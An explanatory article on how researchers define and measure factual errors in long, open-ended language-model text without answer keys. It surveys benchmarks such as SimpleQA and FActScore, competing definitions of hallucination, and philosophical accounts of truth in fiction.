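# Defining and Scoring Factual Error in Open-Ended AI Text Without Reference Answers

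## What it means to check open-ended text without an answer key

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text one word or word fragment at a time. People ask them short questions and also request biographies, encyclopedia-style articles, explanations and stories. A request such as "write a biography of the painter Mohammed Racim" calls for open-ended generation, meaning text written in reply to a request that many different texts could satisfy. The replies tend to be fluent, but some of their statements are factual errors, meaning false statements about the world that are presented as true.

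Those errors are hard to count. For a quiz question, somebody can write down the right answer beforehand (a reference answer) and mark every reply against it, but a correct biography doesn't have to match any one text. Researchers have had to find other ways to decide which statements count as errors and to turn their findings into a score for comparing models.

### Short answers and long text

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that includes the question "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" The stored answer is June 24, 1896, so a grader only has to check whether a reply gives that date. The test is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

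Most of the work in SimpleQA went into wording the questions so that each had exactly one indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right; the question writer has to ask "which city" or "which company". After that, marking is nearly mechanical. A grader, the model or pipeline that judges replies automatically, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" records abstention, where a model declines to answer instead of guessing. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies themselves, they disagreed with the grader on two.

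Answer keys can be faulty too. The same team estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were defective, in some cases because reputable websites contradicted each other (two of them give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve). Haas and colleagues later removed 145 of 1,218 questions, about 12%, when they compared sources. They had already been favouring questions that leading models got wrong, and faulty keys would be more common among those, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. Both teams had an existing list of answers to correct, unlike someone checking open-ended text without a key.

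A biography of Racim has no answer key. One text may open with his birth date and another may leave it out without either being wrong. A text can also get the date right and everything else wrong, so a single mark of right or wrong is close to useless. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of individual sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed true and unsupported information. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a short reply usually makes one claim (here, one statement taken from a text and judged on its own), so one label covers it, whereas in a long reply someone has to identify which parts are false.

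A model can answer a short question correctly and still get the same fact wrong in a longer text, so its score on birth dates may not show how reliable its biographies are. Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions predicts accuracy in long text. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this by asking 16 models five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, both singly and combined into one long request. For roughly a quarter of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, usually answering the single question correctly and making the error in the long reply. Accuracy also fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. The models were small (1 to 12 billion parameters), so the size of the gap may differ for today's leading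 systems, but the results are a reason not to assume that there is no gap.

That study could still use an answer key because its long requests specified the five facts to include. An ordinary request for a biography doesn't specify any, which makes abstention hard to detect. A grader can record a refusal to answer a quiz question, but when a model abstains in a biography by leaving out a detail it would have got wrong, the grader has no list of required facts that would reveal the omission.

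### Why comparing the wording fails

The obvious substitute for a reference answer is a reference text. For example, a person writes a good biography, and a program measures how closely the model's version resembles it. Researchers worked this way for years, chiefly using BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summarisation. Both scores count the words and word sequences that two texts share.

Suppose the reference text contains the sentence "Mohammed Racim was born on June 24, 1896". If a model writes "Mohammed Racim was born on June 24, 1898", seven of its eight words match, so a word-overlap score barely penalizes the wrong year. The statement "The artist came from Algeria" is true, but it shares no words with the reference sentence and gets no credit because the reference doesn't mention that fact.

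The problem also appears in real data. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examines one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative, had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. A system produced a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, which gets the first name, the party and the outcome wrong. That summary scored 45.7 out of 100 on the single-word version of ROUGE, higher than the 38.4 average of the best system in the study. Across the whole sample, ROUGE scores had a correlation of 0.095 to 0.125 with human judgments of factual correctness, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning and so allows for paraphrase, did no better at 0.116.

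Comparing text with reference answers works even less well when the text is longer. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, studied paragraph-length answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. As a baseline, they submitted the question itself, copied five times, as the answer. On the validation questions it scored 20.0, higher than two systems that looked up documents before writing (16.1 and 18.5). Their own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer scored 21.2 when compared with the other human answers. Yet when volunteers saw the two side by side, 68% preferred the human answer and 14% the system's. These problems arose even though each question had about 12 human answers on average. The problem is even clearer for stories, where *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question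 Answering* (2023) calls comparison with a single reference "not meaningful".

People can read a whole text and judge it, but the volunteers in the Reddit study reported that they often didn't know the subject well enough to tell whether an answer was correct, and that each pair of answers took about two minutes of careful reading. Partly correct answers were especially hard for them to judge. Judging one claim at a time is much easier, and a machine can attempt it too.

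### Agreement with a document and agreement with the world

Before judging a claim, an evaluator has to decide what it should agree with. Summarisation researchers call agreement with a supplied document faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality.

Faithfulness to a document and factual accuracy require different answers whenever the document is wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a model that is given a text with 2001 as Google's founding year but answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the text. The paper treats this case as a weakness of the distinction, but it seems at least as good a reason to keep it, since a reader who wants a summary of the text needs a different answer from one who wants the founding date.

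A second distinction is between two kinds of unfaithful text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In its example, an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. The article also discusses COVID-19 vaccines but doesn't mention China, so a summary that adds that China has begun clinical trials of one is an extrinsic hallucination, even though the claim may be true.

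How often unsupported material is true depends heavily on who wrote it. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine each of 2,500 summaries, four-fifths of them written by machines and the rest by BBC journalists. About three-quarters of the summaries contained material that the article did not support, and the rate was similar for journalists (77%) and machines (73% to 79%). The journalists were adding background they knew, which the study presumed to be correct, whereas over 90% of the models' extrinsic additions were false. The label "extrinsic" therefore covered both journalists' knowledge and models' inventions, which could be told apart only by checking them against evidence outside the article.

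This limitation is nearly total for open-ended text. The request "write a biography of Mohammed Racim" supplies only a name, so almost everything in the reply, true or false, goes beyond the source and would count as extrinsic in Ji's sense. With so little source material to compare the reply against, checking it for errors means checking its factuality rather than its faithfulness.

### How the word "hallucination" changed its meaning

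Ji and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it described programs that usefully filled in missing detail, for instance when sharpening a blurred image. It became a term for errors when researchers applied it to language. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", and researchers on summarisation soon used it for unsupported details. In a table of early definitions in *AI Hallucinations* (2024), most of those up to 2020 define the fault relative to an input, as output that adds to it or fails to correspond to it. Open-ended text was the exception in those years. Maynez and colleagues remarked in passing that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text", because a program that continues a story is supposed to make things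 up.

Then people began to ask chatbots about the world without giving them a document first. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reflects this change by dividing hallucinations into two kinds. A closed-domain hallucination adds information to a context that the model was told to stick to, while an open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to a particular context. To measure the open-domain kind, OpenAI had to collect replies flagged as false and then assemble correct facts to compare them with "where it was possible to do so". In a footnote, OpenAI expresses regret about the word "hallucination" because it may suggest a human mind. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) made a similar division into faithfulness and factuality hallucinations. The older senses remain in use alongside newer ones. Some authors now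 call output extrinsic when it lacks grounding in the model's training data, and *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factuality altogether.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a model that, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. "Factual error" is a safer term for a false statement, as long as the writer also specifies which world the statement is about.

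### The procedure in outline

Most current work on factual error in long text goes through the same six steps.

1. The evaluator decides what counts: which world the statements have to match, and which false statements are errors.
2. The evaluator chooses prompts whose replies will contain plenty of statements that evidence can settle.
3. A person or a program splits each reply into claims.
4. The grader judges each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, usually by comparing it with an evidence source such as Wikipedia or web search results.
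5. The evaluator turns the verdicts into a score, of which the simplest is the share of claims that are supported.
6. People judge a sample of the same claims, to find out how often the grader is wrong.

Steps three to five are together called "decompose-then-verify". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes them as a chain in which one model produces the claims and another labels each claim using retrieved evidence. Some researchers label units other than claims. Obeso and colleagues label entities, such as named people, places and organisations, dates, and citations, because an entity occupies a definite stretch of the text. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong.

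Checking open-ended text without a reference answer still requires evidence, but the evidence is gathered after the model replies. For an answer key, a question writer looks up Racim's birth date in advance. When a model writes a biography of Racim instead, nobody knows which facts will need checking until the text exists, so a grader has to look up the evidence afterwards, claim by claim. The evidence for the birth date is the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat the fixed answer key as a special case of the general procedure.

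When a grader has no answer key and looks up evidence after the text is written, the search may find nothing useful. SimpleQA could drop a question when no good source was found for it, but a grader of open-ended text has to deal with whatever the model wrote, so it needs a verdict for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. For example, *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) retrieves the top ten search snippets for a sentence and lets the grader answer "support", "refute" or "not enough information".

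Not every grader searches for every claim. *EAVer* (2026) has a single model list the claims in a reply, rate its confidence in each, and group them by the entity they concern. The model runs a search for a group only if its confidence in at least one of the group's claims is medium or low. This avoids many searches, since replies in the training data contain about 13 claims each, but the model checks the remaining groups against only its own memory.

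## When a false statement counts as a hallucination

Before counting the errors in a text, an evaluator has to decide which false statements are errors. A novel contains thousands of false statements and nobody asks the publisher for a correction, while a single wrong date in an encyclopedia is a fault. Researchers have proposed at least three definitions of hallucination that draw the line in different places. Five made-up examples show how far apart they are:

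- A short story gives Trieste as the birthplace of an invented character, Marta Kessel.
- A historical novel sets the Battle of Waterloo, which took place in June 1815, in 1816.
- A later chapter of the story about Marta mentions "her native Vienna".
- An encyclopedia-style article dates the Battle of Waterloo to 1816.
- A persuasive essay about public libraries quotes Marie Curie in praise of them, in words that she never said.

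### Any statement false of the actual world

The simplest definition counts any statement that is false about the actual world as a hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) comes close to this, defining hallucination as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". Under the simplest definition, the date in the encyclopedia article is clearly a hallucination, because 1816 is the wrong year.

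Stories are a problem for this definition. Marta Kessel doesn't exist, so the sentence about her birthplace looks false in the same way as the wrong date. Some philosophers would deny that it is false. *Predelli on Fictional Discourse* (2022) discusses the view that a sentence containing an invented name, such as "Emma Woodhouse", expresses no proposition and so can't be false. The definition also fails to explain what goes wrong when Marta's birthplace changes to Vienna. She wasn't born in either city, so the second statement is no worse than the first, yet any attentive reader would call only the second one a mistake.

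Alansari and Luqman distinguish hallucination from creativity, which they describe as deliberate and goal-driven, but they acknowledge that creative writing leaves a "gray zone" between the two.

### Any statement that the training data does not support

*HalluLens* instead defines a hallucination as a mismatch with what the model had access to, either in training or in the user's input, and a factual error as a mismatch with an outside authority on what is true. Suppose a user asks in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games in summer 2024, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. A model does hallucinate if it describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist. It also hallucinates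 if a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, asks where they took place according to the document, and gets the true answer, "Paris".

This split helps developers avoid choosing the wrong remedy. A model that abstains when it is unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, while access to current documents can correct outdated answers. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, similarly treats outdated knowledge, such as naming Chang'an as the capital of China, as error but not hallucination, and keeps the word for facts that a model misremembers and for wrong generalisations beyond its data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Augenstein and colleagues (2024) in distinguishing hallucination from factuality, and takes three of its tests from *HalluLens*.

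If any web page in the training data wrongly dates the Battle of Waterloo to 1816, a model that repeats the date is not hallucinating under this definition, whether it is writing a novel or an encyclopedia article. *HalluLens* explicitly accepts support from "any part of the training data". Developers train large models on much of the public web, which very likely includes a wrong year for a famous battle, so on a strict reading many errors that readers would want to know about don't count as hallucinations.

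It also counts some true statements as hallucinations. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that adds noise so that no single training example leaves much trace in the model. They define a hallucination as a claim that the training data does not support, and they accept that this includes correct facts from outside the data. Annotators rated claims separately for truth and for support in the source article, on 15 topics where both an ordinary and a privately trained model had done fairly well. The average score for truth was 0.51 for the ordinary model and 0.43 for the private one, a gap of 0.08. For support, the scores were 0.54 and 0.32, a gap of 0.22. The sample is small, but private training appears to lower the support score nearly three times as much as the truth score.

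It is also unclear what "support" should include. If it covers only statements that appear in the data, correct inferences count as hallucinations. Xu points out that nobody wants a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" to answer that it doesn't know 1\*2. But extending support to everything that follows from the data would require working out what follows from a large part of the web.

Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Ramesh and colleagues chose an old model, GPT-J, because its training data is public, and *HalluLens* builds its questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. The definition helps a developer who wants to know why a model went wrong, but the origin of the mistake makes no difference to someone who reads in an encyclopedia-style article that Waterloo took place in 1816.

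### Any statement false in the world that the task sets

Liu and colleagues give up the idea of one standard for every text. In their definition, each task comes with a reference world, the body of facts against which someone judges a statement, and a hallucination is a statement that is false in that world. The definition has four main parts:

- The reference world is W = (S, H, R). S is the set of states that the world could be in, H is the set of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is a set of rules for which combinations of state and history are admissible.
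- The view function V(W, x) picks out the part of W that is relevant to an input x. In practice Liu and colleagues use it for what the model can see, which is the whole article in summarisation and nothing at all when a model answers from memory.
- The conflict policy P settles which source wins when sources disagree, for example "the document overrides outside knowledge".
- The truth function T(x, c) assigns to a claim c, given the input x, one of three values: true, false or unknown. Its value depends on both W and P.

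An output y hallucinates if and only if its set of claims, C(y), contains at least one claim c for which T(x, c) = false.

Their Sherlock Holmes example shows why the parts matter. The model has a passage that gives Holmes's address but replies that he has no real one. Suppose an evaluator fills in the parts as Liu and colleagues do for summarisation, so that S contains the facts stated in the passage, R makes the passage authoritative, V shows the model all of it, and P lets nothing override it. The model's claim is then false. If another evaluator fills S with real-world facts and uses P to put them first, the same claim is true. The evaluators agree about Holmes and about what the model said, and reach different verdicts only because they chose different W and P.

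In this scheme, an unknown claim is not a hallucination. In another of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup* with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. The claim about the capital is false because the document contradicts it, but the claim about the population is unknown because the document doesn't mention one.

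The reference world for the story about Marta is the story's own. The sentence that places her birth in Trieste is true there because it helps establish the facts of that world. "Her native Vienna" is false there because it contradicts the earlier chapter, which is already in the history. The encyclopedia article's reference world is the actual one, where its date is false. Only the novel remains unsettled. The real date of Waterloo applies if the request is for a novel that follows the historical record, but not if it is for an alternative history, and most requests don't specify either.

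A request can also directly set facts about an invented world. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked four models for short stories in which a given conspiracy theory or piece of fiction was true. One small model often wrote stories in which the statement was false and a single character believed it, and in some of them it remained only that character's belief. A fact-checker comparing those stories with the actual world might find no errors, but the narration was wrong about the world the request had set.

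| Example | False of the actual world? | Unsupported by training data? | False in the reference world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented character's birthplace | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes, on a literal reading | No |
| Wrong battle date in a novel | Yes | Only if no training text has that date | Depends on whether the request calls for real history |
| Story contradicts an earlier chapter | No basis for preferring either chapter | Both versions are; the contradiction itself counts in *HalluLens* if the earlier chapter was in the input | Yes |
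| Wrong battle date in an encyclopedia-style article | Yes | Only if no training text has that date | Yes |
| Invented quotation in an essay | Yes | Yes, unless the quotation was already in circulation | Yes if the reference facts rule it out, otherwise unknown |

Of the three definitions, only the reference-world one classifies both of Marta's birthplaces as an ordinary reader would, which is a good reason to prefer it for open-ended text. But Liu and colleagues concede that no complete reference world exists for open questions about the actual world, so an evaluator has to use a bounded substitute such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. The evaluator is then checking consistency with that source rather than truth, and if the copy contains a wrong date, a model that gives the right one will appear to hallucinate. They also concede that conflict policies can be subjective, but argue that evaluators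 already make these choices without stating them and should state them.

Another problem is that one false claim makes the entire output a hallucination, so a biography with one wrong date gets the same verdict as one with forty. For long text, the truth function is more useful when applied to each claim separately.

### What a novelist asserts

Whether the novel's wrong date is an error depends on what storytellers commit themselves to. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a second lieutenant potters in a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary senses, but different rules apply to them. People who assert something commit themselves to its truth and to believing it, must be able to offer evidence or reasons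 for it, and should not be stating what is already obvious to everyone present. Shanahan's report is defective if she breaks any of these rules, but none of them applies to Murdoch's sentence.

In Searle's account, Murdoch is pretending to make assertions, but she doesn't intend to deceive anyone, just as someone impersonating Nixon in charades doesn't. Shared conventions suspend the rules that normally tie an assertion to the world, while the words keep their usual meanings. Searle rejected the view that storytelling is a separate kind of speech act with its own rules. He argued that readers would then have to learn a second, fictional meaning for every sentence. Philosophers still dispute this, but on either view the storyteller isn't asserting that Marta came from Trieste.

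Searle also concluded that "no textual property, syntactical or semantic" identifies a text as fiction. The sentence "The Battle of Waterloo took place in 1816" could appear word for word in both the novel and the encyclopedia article, so its wording alone doesn't determine which rules a grader should apply. Searle held that the author's intention decides whether a text is fiction. This test is hard to apply to language models because it is far from settled whether they have intentions of the relevant sort. An evaluator can look at the request instead, since someone who asks for a story, unlike someone who asks for an article, has accepted the conventions of fiction.

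The pretence seems to cover real facts inside a story too. Murdoch's sentence names a real city and a real month, but Searle argues that she doesn't commit herself to the truth of any of it. A novelist can also make ordinary assertions, though. If the author of the Waterloo novel vouches for its dates in the preface, then dating the battle to 1816 is an error by the ordinary standard. A user who asks a model for a historically accurate novel has arguably asked for the same guarantee.

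### What is true in a story

"Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" seems true, although Holmes never existed. In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) proposed that such sentences often carry an unstated prefix, "in the Sherlock Holmes stories", which makes them true. This partly explains the quarrel over Holmes's address, because a person who asks where Holmes lives normally means the question with the prefix, and the model's reply leaves it out.

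Lewis defined the prefix using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Among the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact instead of as fiction, some differ least from the actual world. A statement is true in the story if it is true in all of those. An alternative version uses the worlds that differ least from what the community that produced the story believed. The requirement that someone tells the story as known fact reflects how storytellers ordinarily purport to be telling the truth about matters they know, as Lewis put it in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983).

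On this account, real facts carry over into a story unless the story displaces them. If a novel describes Waterloo without dating it, the battle took place in 1815 in that novel. If the novel sets the battle in 1816, then 1816 is the true date in the novel, because the battle took place that year in any world where someone could tell the novel as known fact. The date is still false of the actual world, without contradiction. Some questions have no answer even within a story. Inspector Lestrade's blood type differs across the relevant worlds, so a claim about it is neither true nor false in the Holmes stories, much like a claim about the population of Freedonia.

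Mistakes about the real world can be harder to classify than a wrong date. In one story, Holmes concludes that a Russell's viper reached its victim by climbing a rope, but Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) retells the objection that this snake is not a constrictor and could not have climbed it. Perhaps vipers in Holmes's world can climb ropes. Lewis suggested that Holmes may instead have been wrong, since the story "never quite says" that he was right. Similarly, if the narrator mentions Marta's native Vienna, the story has contradicted itself, but if Marta tells a border guard that she is from Vienna, she may be lying. A grader that checks stories for contradictions must therefore track who is speaking.

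Philosophers also disagree about how many real-world facts are true in a story. The Reality Principle, the general rule derived from Lewis, holds that if something would be the case were the story's direct truths real, it is also true in the story. *Fictional truth* defends the principle but acknowledges counterexamples that have led many philosophers to reject it as a universal rule. An evaluator can judge contradictions between a story's explicit statements more reliably than contradictions with facts it only implies.

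### Where working tools draw the line

Builders of automatic graders have mostly settled these questions by simply choosing a rule. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) checks only claims about "entities or events in the real world" and skips advice, fictional stories and subjective opinions. It finds about 0.03 checkable claims per sentence in creative stories. Under this rule, it should check neither of Marta's birthplaces. In the library essay, it should skip the opinion that cities ought to fund libraries but check the statement that Curie said certain words, because that statement describes an event.

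Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, sort hallucinations into 11 types and exclude "artistic or creative fiction" from the group they call fabrication. One of their examples is an answer that explains why tropical seas are turquoise by citing an underwater crystal network called the Sapphire Lattice. This invention would be acceptable in a fantasy story, but it is a fabricated entity when given as an answer to a factual question. Under their labelling instructions, each type of factual error applies only when the task calls for real-world accuracy.

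The two tools treat "her native Vienna" differently. *HAD* has a separate type for contradictions within an output and requires stories to be coherent and logically consistent, so the change of birthplace counts as a hallucination. *VERISCORE* is built to ignore stories, so it would not catch the change. It would probably also miss the wrong date in a historical novel, even if the user had asked for accuracy.

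The Curie quotation is an example of what *HAD* calls fictional attribution, which is invented information about real people or things. Xu, Hu and colleagues are not quite consistent about this type. Their definition covers claims and quotations that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove directly, but their labelling criteria require an error that careful analysis can refute. A quotation that nobody can trace or rule out would meet the definition but not the criteria.

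### The defence of confabulation

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) think that efforts to eliminate models' false statements overlook their uses. They compare these statements to the way people fill gaps in their knowledge with a plausible story. They scored responses from three dialogue datasets for narrativity, which is roughly how much a text resembles a story. Responses labelled as hallucinations scored higher than the others in all three: 0.62 against 0.52, 0.66 against 0.56, and 0.66 against 0.64. More story-like responses also tended to score higher on an automatic measure of coherence. Sui and colleagues suggest that a model's tendency to confabulate may be tied to its ability to write coherent narrative, so removing the tendency could damage the ability.

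The evidence for this is thin. Humans wrote the original responses in the first collection, so the labelled hallucinations there were not a model's. The third collection was the only one in which all the hallucinated responses came from a language model, and it had the smallest gap. Narrativity also explained almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 0 means it explains nothing). Sui and colleagues caution against concluding that narrativity causes coherence, and say that experiments with people are needed to establish whether readers benefit.

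A false sentence can make an article more vivid or give a novelist an idea, but stronger evidence of these benefits would not make it true. Even enthusiasts for invention tend to separate usefulness from truth. In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) deliberately trained a small model to produce surreal text, such as an account of what a supernova tastes like. Several of their ten early users found that the results prompted new ideas. Pilcher and Tütüncü nevertheless call for clear labels, informed consent and separate "imaginative" and "factual" modes. Text labelled as imaginative is not presented as fact, so its inventions are not factual errors.

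### False, unconfirmed and dishonest statements

A statement that lacks support may still be true. To show that the Curie quotation is false, an evaluator needs evidence that she didn't say it, and an empty search result is weak evidence of that. The difference between unsupported and false has a large effect on reported error rates. Annotators working with Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with search results and found that the results contradicted 9 and left 135 unsettled. The tool labels both groups unsupported, so only about one in sixteen of the unsupported claims in that sample had evidence against it.

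An error is also different from a lie, because whether a statement is an error depends on the facts, not on what the speaker believes. Someone who believes that Waterloo took place in 1816 and writes that it did has made an error without lying. Searle treats lying as breaking one of the rules of assertion, whereas fiction suspends those rules.

Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for cases where a model has a wrong picture of the world, and to exclude cases where training has rewarded it for sounding certain. Their formal test can't separate the two, because it covers only the claims in the output, and a false claim fails whatever its cause. This is an advantage for counting factual errors, since the evaluator needs only the statement and the evidence, and doesn't have to determine what, if anything, the model believed.

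### Four questions to ask of a statement

An evaluator can decide most cases by asking four questions in order.

1. *Is the statement put forward as true?* Advice, opinions and hypothetical examples drop out here. So does irony: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a newspaper article full of relentless irony is still non-fiction, although its author doesn't mean the sentences literally. Narration in a story stays in, because a storyteller purports to be reporting facts. The Curie quotation stays in as well, since the essay works only if readers believe that she said it.

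2. *Of which world?* The request usually settles this. Marta's birthplace belongs to the story, and the encyclopedia article's date for Waterloo to the actual world. The novel's date belongs to the story unless the user asked for historical accuracy or the text vouches for it. Errors about an invented world and errors about the actual one should go into separate counts, because a reader who wants to know whether a model can be trusted on history learns little from its slips about Marta.

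3. *Is it specific enough to check?* "Waterloo took place in 1816" is, and "Waterloo changed everything" is not. Hedges have to stay attached to the claim. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is likely true" as though it were "X is true", and would assess a statement of likelihood only if it is definite enough to be falsifiable, such as "70% likely".

4. *Is it false, or only unconfirmed?* Reliable histories of the battle refute 1816, so that claim is contradicted. If a search finds no trace of the Curie quotation, the claim is inconclusive. If the essay says that she spoke the words in 1936, the claim is contradicted, because she died in 1934.

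## Why text about people, places and works is the easiest to check

"The Battle of Waterloo took place in 1816" is easy to refute because it names a battle and a year, so anyone can look up the battle and compare the dates. Much of the research on factual error in long text depends on statements like this, which evaluators get by asking models to write about entities such as people, places and works. Biographies have been popular for good practical reasons, but results from them carry over to other kinds of text less well than one might hope.

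### What a checker needs

A text about an entity names its subject, and the name can be used as a search term. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used these names to collect evidence independently of anything a model wrote. They searched Google for each of 7,917 entities and kept the usable pages among the top ten results, about six per entity. They inspected the pages for 100 entities and found relevant ones for every entity. No single search could collect the evidence needed to check an answer to a question like "Why do empires fall?", because the answer might bring in almost anything.

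Statements about entities also tend to be specific. One biography that Min and colleagues checked says the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25, 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020. Another calls the baseball player Eric Hacker the International League's pitcher of the year, but he had been its pitcher of the week. Both are questions of fact, and a checker can underline the few words that are wrong.

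Some errors involve more than a wrong name, date or number. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported claims from one system and found that 10 contained a wrong number, date or name that a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted. Checking another seven required reading a whole page. For example, a biography lists *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. Five more were subjective, often because the system had copied somebody's praise from Wikipedia. Obeso and colleagues, who train detectors to flag false entities as a model writes, found that their labels sometimes covered longer phrases, such as "at his residence in San Diego".

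### How many checkable claims a text contains

Song and colleagues measured how much there is to check in different kinds of text. They collected model replies to 200 prompts for each of most kinds and used *VERISCORE* to extract the verifiable claims, meaning those specific enough to check.

| Kind of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Creative stories | 0.03 |
| Replies to prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations | 0.92 |
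| Explanations for lay readers | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Replies to LongFact prompts | 2.24 |
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 2.31 |

LongFact is a set of questions, written by GPT-4, that ask for detailed replies about particular objects or broad concepts. To get 100 claims, an evaluator needs about 48 sentences of biography, 109 sentences of ordinary chat or more than 3,000 sentences of fiction.

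Lay explanations come close to biographies on this count, but their claims are harder to check. In samples of 200, claims from biographies averaged 7 words and claims from lay explanations averaged 12. Part of that gap may exist because a different tool extracted each sample, but longer claims give a checker more parts to confirm.

### The FActScore study

Min and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of test in 2023. They chose 183 people from Wikidata, a structured database related to Wikipedia. All of them had Wikipedia pages, and they varied in nationality, profession and level of fame. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by each person's name, to OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT and to PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

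The team excluded replies in which a system declined to answer. InstructGPT split each remaining biography into atomic facts, which are claims containing a single piece of information, and human annotators corrected the result. Other annotators compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. The annotation cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled each claim in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT's biographies, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for PerplexityAI's.

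| System | Prompts answered | Claims per biography | Score (average share of claims supported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI's score is less impressive than it looks, because a system with a search engine could have got everything right by copying the correct Wikipedia page. Its citations also did little to help a reader tell which sentences were supported, since they appeared in 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

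The score rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. The annotators' agreement suggests that biographies meet the first assumption fairly well. Wikipedia nearly meets the third. Only one of the 30 errors arose from an inconsistency in Wikipedia, about how many awards Sajid Nadiadwala had won for a film.

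The open web is a less consistent source. *WildHallucinations* examined 119 claims that its grader marked unsupported in text from two models with web search, and traced about 18% of them to websites that contradicted each other. For instance, two pages gave different job titles for Dongmei Zhang of Microsoft.

Choosing biographies does not make every claim equally important. In one text from *WildHallucinations*, the claim that the University of Cambridge is a university counts as much as the year of its founding. Min and colleagues themselves give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

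### Obscure people and long texts

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it uses a search engine, which should help most with obscure people. Search helped more in *WildHallucinations*, where models that had it did better on rare entities than models without it. But the two studies measured rarity differently. *WildHallucinations* used the probability that a small language model assigned to each name, which is a rough guide because a famous person can have an unusual name.

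All three systems in the 2023 study also made more errors later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggested that this happens because training text mentions basic facts such as nationality and profession more often than the details that come later, and because one error may lead to another.

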